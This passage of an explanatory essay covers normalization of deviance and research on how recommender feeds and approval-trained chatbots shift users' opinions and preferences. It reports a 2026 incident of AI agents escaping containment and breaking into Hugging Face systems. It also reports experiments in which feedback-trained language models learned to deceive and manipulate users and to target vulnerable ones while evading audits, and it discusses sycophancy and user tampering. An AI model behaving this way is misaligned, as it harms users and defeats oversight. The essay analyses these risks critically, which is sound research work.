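The temperature study comes closest to supplying real numbers. If people judge the weather against the average of two to eight years earlier, their baseline trails by about five years. If the climate warms steadily by 0.03°C a year, they perceive a gap of about 0.15°C, however long the warming lasts. Moore and colleagues found something similar when they applied their estimated baseline to climate projections. Temperatures rose a great deal, but their difference from the moving baseline was hard to distinguish from zero throughout the century.

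### Whether small steps make wrongdoing easier to accept

Gino and Bazerman (2009) should carry no weight as evidence that moral standards slip in the same way. The paper reported that people are more likely to overlook unethical behavior in others when it worsens gradually than when it changes abruptly. That would be direct evidence for the model, but Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025, he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers who published with Francesca Gino disclose where their data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study. The replication didn't confirm the original result. He also stated that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

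Other experiments point the opposite way. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes four studies by Nils Köbis and colleagues, in which players bid for construction contracts and could bribe the official who awarded them. Some players could offer the official a private vacation right away, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others had to start with a banquet, which helped them in a quarter of the later rounds, and could add the vacation afterward. Both routes to the vacation cost the same in total. Players were much more likely to bribe when they could do it in one large step.

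Players also rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so those who took the large step knew it was worse. Köbis suggests that people may find a single act easier to justify to themselves than a series. But a short game can't reproduce years of small favors, and *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports contrary evidence that a series of gradually increasing infractions made people behave less ethically, because they found ways to avoid applying their moral standards to what they were doing.

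These experiments concern people's own conduct, but approval of an optimizer depends on whether other people accept what it does. A closer comparison is an experiment in which professional auditors evaluated executives' financial reporting. The auditors saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone, but they didn't react to whether the conditions formed a slippery slope. The evidence that gradual change alone makes people tolerate wrongdoing is much weaker than the evidence about fish or the weather. This may be because people can recognize a bribe without remembering last year, but need a comparison to tell whether fish are scarce.

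### When an organization's own record becomes the standard

Organizations also have baselines, in the form of targets, procedures and past approvals, and these can interact with the baselines of the people they serve. Gilchrist describes how visitors to Britain's national parks repeatedly see degraded landscapes inside protected areas and come to regard them as what nature looks like. This reinforces the low standard that the institutions already apply.

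The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a more dangerous version of this shift in her work on the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. She called it the normalization of deviance: an organization comes to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because nothing terrible has followed. Engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and after each safe return NASA treated the erosion as a little more acceptable. No one had to be reckless or dishonest for this to happen, and the managers who approved *Challenger*'s last launch sincerely believed it was safe.

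Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof. At NASA, engineers who wanted a delay eventually had to prove that a launch was unsafe.
- Past success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Divisions of labor and layers of reporting keep warnings from the people who could act on them, as happened before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.
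- Regulators gradually lose their independence. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

A safe flight is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call the inference from past success logically invalid. But safe flights are weak evidence about rare disasters. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, and a vehicle that failed on one flight in ten would still complete 24 in a row about 8 percent of the time. In the drift model, an organization that compares each risk only with the last one it accepted has a baseline that catches up completely after every decision (α = 1), so it will approve any sequence of risks as long as each step is small enough.

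In the *Challenger* case, unlike the fisheries, some people objected to the lower standard. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters opposed launching because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the seals would fail. Managers overruled them. People inside the organization had also raised concerns in the other two cases. An organization's official standard can therefore drift even when some of its members' standards don't, and its formal approval can hide their objections.

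Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at once in the companies building the most advanced AI. When a model passes its evaluations and causes no disaster after release, developers take this as support for both the model and the evaluations, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. The companies also write, run and enforce many of the safety policies meant to constrain them. As a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical, Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

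The mechanisms are plausible, but there is still little evidence that they are causing drift in AI companies. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations drift without a disaster or correct themselves in time. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The Hugging Face break-in was a serious failure of containment, but attributing it to normalization would require knowing which warnings came earlier and whether people had gradually come to accept them.

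Barkett and colleagues propose requiring new evidence of safety for every generation of systems, whatever happened with the previous one. This would stop the last approval from serving as the baseline. Someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that person's standard could drift too. They therefore also want outside evaluators who don't depend on the developers for access or money, and who can publish what they find.

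## What recommender systems have been shown to change in their users

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will watch, like or buy, and it learns from what the person does next. It therefore responds as people get used to what it shows them, whereas the fish stocks Pauly described didn't respond when scientists got used to their smaller size.

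*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes this loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The system represents each user's tastes as a long list of numbers inferred from past behavior. When the user needs more videos, it scores millions of candidates by predicted watch time and the predicted likelihood of a like or share, then sends the 10 to 20 with the highest scores. The system updates the list of numbers based on which videos the user watches or swipes past, and this changes the next scores. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the system sends 20 to 40 batches.

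As a recommender system and its user respond to each other, the system's estimate of the user's preferences can change, and so can the preferences themselves. Either way, the recommendations come to fit the user better, so we can't tell from the fit alone which one changed.

An experiment on the same platform shows how hard they are to separate. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

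The reminders were meant to get people to bed, but they led the system to recommend more celebrity videos, which kept people awake. Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked these videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little evidence to correct the error until the reminders supplied it. On this account, people's tastes stayed the same and the system's estimates of them improved. The platform's logs are consistent with this, since exposure to related categories changed too. But the study measured only behavior on the app, so some users may also have acquired a taste for celebrity videos or a habit of staying up.

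### Choices and ratings

Clicks are the easiest thing for a recommender to change, because people can only choose from what they see. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then picked the next one from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants always got two videos from each side of the debate, while others got three from the same side as the video they had just seen and one from the other.

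Liberals shown slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals shown balanced ones. Among conservatives, the slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos by 12 points. Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the recommended videos were different, so the shift in clicks could have happened without any change in taste.

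Much larger experiments have the same problem. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix that divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. This is a good way to measure how visibility affects viewing, but to test whether tastes had changed, researchers would have to show all the groups the same selection of titles afterward and see whether they still chose differently.

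A recommender system's predictions can sway people's ratings, even though people give them after trying something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people saw a system's prediction of how much they would like a television program, watched it, and immediately rated it. Their ratings moved toward the prediction, and the effect grew roughly linearly with how far the researchers had shifted the displayed number. Jesse Bockstedt explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that this happens even when the predictions are random.

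It is less clear that people enjoyed the programs more. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the last number they had seen. They may have treated a high prediction as evidence that the program was good. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes later experiments in which graphical displays weakened the effect more than numerical ones, though no design removed it. Part of the effect arose because the prediction and the viewer's answer used similar scales, and that part probably changes how people report their enjoyment more than the enjoyment itself.

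The system then takes in the distorted ratings as data, which *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* identifies as a source of worse recommendations later. In an invented example, a viewer would give a program 3 stars if she saw no prediction. The system shows her a prediction of 4.5, which moves her rating 30 percent of the way there, to 3.45. Measured against that rating, the prediction is off by 1.05 stars, but its true error is 1.5.

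If the system then uses the rating she reports as its next prediction for similar programs, the error shrinks each time and the prediction approaches 3. Anchoring alone only delays the correction. But if her taste also moves a tenth of the way toward each prediction she sees, her taste and the prediction meet at about 3.19 stars. The system then predicts her ratings perfectly, and nobody could tell from its accuracy that her taste had moved too.

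### What X's algorithm did to opinions

The best evidence that an ordinary feed can change what people think comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts and adds some from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they do follow. This choice let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

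About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the averages, in percent, for the four groups at the end.

| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
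|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Share Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A small sample can't easily explain that result, because 3,759 people took part in the comparison for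 switching the algorithm off and only 1,206 in the one for switching it on.

On the three opinion questions, people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts opinions fairly quickly and the shift lasts. It could also be a coincidence, since people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average.

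Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and the other one. The sample was too small to compare parties reliably, but the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. The algorithm apparently pushed people further in a direction they were already open to.

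### Why the shift might last

Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the posts people saw and the accounts they followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists than the chronological feed. It also contained about 20 percent more conservative posts, but only 3 percent more liberal ones.

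People who had switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. A user who goes back to the chronological feed would therefore keep seeing some of what the algorithm introduced, which would explain why turning it off had so little effect.

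The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't fully test it. Nobody switched the algorithm on for a group, then switched it off and surveyed the same people's opinions a third time. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the shift lasts by comparing people who had originally chosen different feeds. The asymmetry remained when they adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may still differ in ways they didn't measure, such as how much control people want over what they see. The data on feeds at the end of the study also came from only 599 people.

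Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which suggests that the system was selecting for engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the change in opinions may be a by-product of this selection. The results don't show that X was trying to make its users more conservative, and in another country or year the most engaging political posts might come from the left. The next section explains why an objective can reward shifts in opinion that nobody intended.

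The results also don't show that people endorsed the change, because the survey measured their opinions, not whether they were glad to have formed them. Following an account is a deliberate choice, but it takes one click and is weak evidence of what someone would approve of on reflection. Some participants may have learned something, for instance about inflation, that gave them a good reason to rank it higher. But their feed had fewer than half as many posts from news organizations, so there is no particular reason to think they ended up better informed.

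### Why switching a feed off proves little

Before the X experiment, the largest studies of feeds, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, had found no effect on political attitudes. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

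*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that kept the algorithm but made it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Across 23,377 users, such posts fell from 54 to 36 percent of what people saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A third study removed all reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no effect on polarization, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

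All three studies took something away from people who had already been using the platform. This design cannot detect an influence that lasts after its source is removed, because people who lose the source remain as influenced as those who keep it. On X, switching the algorithmic feed on raised negative sentiment toward Ukraine's president, Zelensky, from 33.4 to 40.9 percent. Among people already on that feed, the figure was 41.0 percent for those who stayed and 40.2 percent for those who left. A researcher who compared only those last two groups would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on opinions of Zelensky.

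Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they note that an increase might have had a larger effect. They also say that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. They found no sign that people who had joined more recently responded differently. That would count against an influence that builds up slowly over years, but it is weaker evidence against one that arrives within weeks, as on X, because nearly all the participants would have been on Facebook long enough to have felt it.

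A simpler explanation for Meta's null results is that Facebook isn't very political. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw there, compared with roughly half of the posts in the X study. Even a large change to a Facebook feed may only slightly change the political information a person gets, especially during a presidential election. Meta's algorithm may therefore have had little effect on opinions to begin with. The X experiment doesn't refute that, but it shows that finding no change in opinions after the algorithm is switched off isn't enough to establish it.

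Experiments in which people deactivated Facebook give some support to the idea that followed accounts sustain an influence on users. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarization, and that deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who deactivate their accounts lose both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. If deactivation changes opinions and switching feeds doesn't, the followed accounts may be responsible. But deactivation also removes everything else people do on the platform, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

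The YouTube experiments added slant instead of removing it, so they avoid the problem with switching off. Slanted recommendations mostly left attitudes unchanged. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1 and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants had to watch a fixed sequence of videos, which for some became increasingly extreme. This didn't change attitudes substantially either.

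These experiments were large enough to detect small immediate effects, so they are good evidence against the claim that one session of slanted recommendations radicalizes most viewers. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and people couldn't subscribe to channels that would keep appearing for weeks. If the influence works mainly through whom people follow, as it may have on X, these experiments would have missed it. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long-term exposure or effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

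A recommender may also change people who don't use it. When an algorithm rewards a certain kind of post, people write more posts of that kind, and users of the chronological feed see them too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limit of the Meta experiments, which randomly changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone they followed kept writing for the algorithm. Comparing the two groups can't reveal the algorithm's effects on the platform as a whole, because both groups are exposed to them.

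### Feelings about the other side, and deeper values

The X experiment found no effect on affective polarization, but other experiments show that feeds can change it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, they used a language model to identify posts in participants' feeds that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down. This changed how participants felt about the other party. X's ordinary algorithm may have had no such effect because it changed the amount of hostile content less, or because it changed many other things at the same time.

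In the study of engagement and divisive content, Twitter users reported how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. Tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected left them feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. It is unknown whether those reactions add up to a lasting attitude.

There is even less evidence about deeper values. The closest thing these experiments measured was party identification, which didn't change on X. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. That is a reasonable guess, but a null result can't distinguish slow change from no change. Party identification is also a poor measure of values,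 because people can change their minds about what a good society looks like without changing parties.

Longer experiments would help. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the Meta studies, says in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that two years instead of three months might have produced a different answer. But platforms can change their algorithms at any time without telling researchers. Over two years, people in the same experimental group could be exposed to several different algorithms, and it would be hard to tell which one had changed their minds.

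## Why training on approval rewards changing the people who approve

A score can reward shifts in opinion like those on X even if nobody wants them. A system that earns points whenever people like what it does can earn more by getting better at pleasing them or by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the story of Alice and her assistant, built a formal model to determine when the second method raises the score.

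### A decision problem with changing preferences

The standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R scores each step, and developers train the system to choose actions that maximize the total score. R never changes, which suits a game with fixed rules. For an assistant, however, R represents what a person wants, so keeping R fixed means assuming that the assistant's actions won't change what that person wants.

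Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
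- R(s, a, s′; θ) is how a person in cognitive state θ evaluates the step from s to s′.

The person's next cognitive state, θ, depends on the system's action, a, so the system's actions can change the function that scores them. The same step can also score differently under different cognitive states, so the developers have to decide which state's evaluations count.

An obvious choice is to score each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. This is the real-time objective:

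U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count toward the total. The objective seems fair because the person living through each moment judges it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning already maximize something close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

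### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He evaluates the two actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
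| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The first time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he still has his original preferences and scores it at −100. After that he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each one at +100. Over H steps, showing him a conspiracy theory every time therefore gives a total score of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), while doing nothing gives 10H.

| Steps (H) | Always influence | Always do nothing |
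|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob scores the same as doing nothing over two steps and higher over three or more. A system that maximizes this objective over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will say he is satisfied if surveyed at the end.

A system can also influence people without persuading them. In another example, a robot and a person cook soup together in a video game. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, and the person comes to enjoy whichever she carries. Someone who enjoys carrying onions has three things to enjoy per soup instead of one. So if she first prefers plates, the robot can raise its score by standing in front of the plates until she gives up and fetches onions.

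A defender of the real-time objective can reply that Bob's later satisfaction is real and, if the numbers are right, outweighs his loss. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding the numbers assumes the two Bobs use a common scale, an assumption philosophers dispute even for a single person at different times. The first Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a loss that grows with the number of steps, but the second Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two would keep raising them without end.

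They also give a case where the objective goes against everyone's wishes. Suppose a person always rates being left alone 5 points higher than being influenced. At first she gives being left alone 5 points and being influenced 0, but after influence she rates both 20 points higher. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185. This seems worse than Bob's case, since neither version of her wants the influence. Someone who thinks the scores measure happiness on a common scale could still accept the result, but giving higher scores doesn't in itself make a person better off.

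We can't tell from the scores alone which influence is objectionable. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is moving she is glad of it and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

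### Why adjusting the horizon isn't enough

Since influencing Bob increases the system's reward only over three or more steps, developers might try to protect him by shortening the horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons, for finite, deterministic settings in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can get a higher long-run average score by changing the person than it ever could without changing her, then every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) changes her when the horizon is long enough.

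This happens because changing someone lowers the system's reward once but raises it at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops, but the same reasoning applies to him. Suppose the converted Bob scored conspiracy theories at only 11, one point more than his natural self gives for being left alone. Converting him would still produce more total reward than leaving him alone once the horizon exceeded 111 steps.

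A shorter horizon helps in two ways. A system can't learn a plan that takes ten steps if its training counts reward over only five, and even a plan that fits may not bring enough reward in that time to make up for what it gives up early on. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less, so she clicks less in future. A system trained only on the next click will keep choosing such headlines, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid them. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked.

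But a longer horizon may create other incentives. Building up an addictive habit takes many steps, so a system that counts only the next click can't learn to plan it, while a system with a longer horizon might. Different kinds of influence are also worthwhile at different horizons. In one constructed example, influence is worthwhile only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Developers would need to know a great deal about their users to find a horizon that rules out every kind of harmful influence.

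Asking for approval at the end strengthens the incentive to change people's preferences. Many chatbots learn from human feedback, where raters compare finished responses and training favors the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to scoring a whole interaction by the preferences the person has at the end of it. Under that objective, converting Bob is worthwhile even if the interaction lasts only one step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he scores the interaction at +100 afterward, compared with +10 if it leaves him alone. The −100 he would have given before his preferences changed is not counted, because the developers ask him only afterward.

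The comparison helps explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A flattering or authoritative response can win a rater over before she rates it. Her deeper preferences needn't change, since θ also includes her beliefs and mood.

### Influence that nobody intends

None of this requires a system to have the goal of changing Bob's mind. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence by its results. An objective creates one if every policy that maximizes it makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. They give the extreme example of an objective that rewards only randomness. The best policy ignores the person completely, yet its random actions may still change her. (Whether influence without intent can count as manipulation is a question for a later section.)

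*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in early experiments that selecting among systems can produce the same effect. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, if developers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, its score improves when it makes better predictions or when its users become more predictable. Developers can try to hide the second route from the recommender by training it to optimize only the immediate result. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works.

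In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point on the current step and raised it by a full point on the next. Always cooperating earned 0 points per step, while always defecting earned −0.5. But a learner that maximized only its current score should defect, and ordinary learners did.

The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only for immediate reward, but cooperation now often became the dominant strategy. Some learners had happened to cooperate, which gave them higher scores by the time the researchers chose which to copy. The population ended up with a strategy that earns more reward in the long run, although no learner planned ahead.

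This result also occurred without selection, so setting an algorithm to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs even when set to ignore the future entirely. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated right after having cooperated, when rewards were higher, and it attributed the benefits of the previous move to the current one.

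Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in any topic it showed them. When the researchers added selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and more. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so they found only that selection increased it, and only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. Among less accurate recommenders, selection was associated with less change in users' interests.

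They tried to fix this by moving the learners between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work for the news recommender.

A company can run the same kind of selection by hand. Suppose it tests two versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with more clicks. If one version happens to narrow people's tastes in a way that makes them click more, it will win the test, even if both versions optimize only for the next click and nobody at the company knows why it won.

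Systems that do plan ahead can find such strategies more directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans used the term "user tampering" for a recommender influencing its users' preferences to raise its reward. In their simulation, a standard Q-learning system learned to make recommendations that shifted which content its users preferred. These users, like those in the news simulation, were programs whose tastes changed by rules the researchers wrote. Such work can show that an algorithm will exploit changeable preferences when this raises its reward, but finding out how changeable real preferences are requires studying people.

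### What chat assistants learn from their users

A chatbot can influence someone in many more ways than a list of videos can. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. In the settings tested, the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

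Such a small group can be enough because a language model's response depends on the conversation so far. The model can learn to manipulate only the users who reward it, so it loses no approval from the other 98 percent. This also makes the behavior hard to catch. If 2 percent of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 50 at random has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of those conversations.

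The users were simulated, so the experiment couldn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used Claude models to classify the conversations. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, and for ones in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant.

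Serious cases were rare. About 0.076 percent of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort beliefs. An assistant may have a hundred million conversations a day, so that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent. They detected no cases of users making value judgments at odds with their own values.

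The assistant mostly distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. It confirmed some people's suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and told others that they were prophets. Users often sought this validation and built on each confirmation, so the claims tended to grow during the conversation. Conversations with vulnerable users, such as people in a crisis, were more likely to have the potential for harm and to show signs of it. As in the simulated result, the risk was concentrated among certain users, but this doesn't show that Claude had learned to target them.

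Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on these ratings alone would encourage more such conversations. However, these users chose to give feedback and may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer to someone else. For example, a person who is tired of a decision may reasonably be glad to hand it over.

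Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people prefer, then reward the assistant according to those predictions rather than raw ratings. They also use training data based on written principles, although human feedback remains central. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave the higher score to the response with the greater potential for harm. Using a model like this may weaken the incentive, but it doesn't remove it.

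The Claude study is evidence of misplaced approval, because people gave good ratings to conversations that may have misled them, but it isn't evidence that their preferences changed. The researchers detected no changes in values, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because they saw only single conversations, in which people seldom explain what they value. To find out whether a real Bob had changed, someone would have to ask him the same questions before and after.

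Experiments show that AI can shift people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. It also cites Costello and colleagues, who found that brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, and if the AI's arguments were sound, those people learned something.

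These studies measured opinions and beliefs. The 28-day experiment run with OpenAI, in which some people came to favor AI over humans, comes closer to measuring a preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values. Someone can come to want a chatbot's company in the evening without valuing friendship any less. None of the chatbot studies here shows a change in abstract values.

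There is evidence that models trained on approval can learn to manipulate simulated people, and that AI can change real people's views. But in the experiments on real people's views, the AI wasn't learning to win their approval. To test the whole mechanism, researchers would have to train an assistant on real people's ratings and measure those people's preferences before and after. Such a study would be hard to run ethically if the expected result were harmful.

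### Whether users would notice and leave

A common objection is that people don't tolerate manipulation for long. Users who feel misled will leave, so a company that wants to keep them has to treat them well. Clickbait is the best evidence for this view. Readers do lose trust in sites that mislead them, which gives a system that optimizes over a long enough horizon a reason to avoid misleading them. Some Claude users also regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, and came back to say that the words weren't really theirs and that they should have trusted their own intuition.

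How well the ability to leave protects users depends partly on how the system is scored. Losing a user lowers total clicks, but it can raise an average. Suppose 50 people rate a service at 5 stars and 50 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.5. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 4. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender judged on accuracy has an incentive to drive people away whenever some kinds of users are easier to predict than others. In their news simulation, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

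The objection also depends on users keeping the standards they would judge the system by. A reader who tires of clickbait still wants good articles, so she can tell that she isn't getting them. But Bob has nothing to complain about after his conversion, and he would be more likely to leave if the conspiracy theories stopped. On X, turning on the algorithm shifted people's opinions without driving them away.

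Users may not notice gradual changes. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that long-term use of a chatbot can narrow the questions people ask while making them more confident in the answers. Fluent, agreeable replies feel like evidence, so people can grow more confident without learning anything new. They think users are probably unaware of this. Their paper sets out a framework and reports no new experiment, so it gives a reason to doubt that people would notice such changes but doesn't measure how often they miss them.

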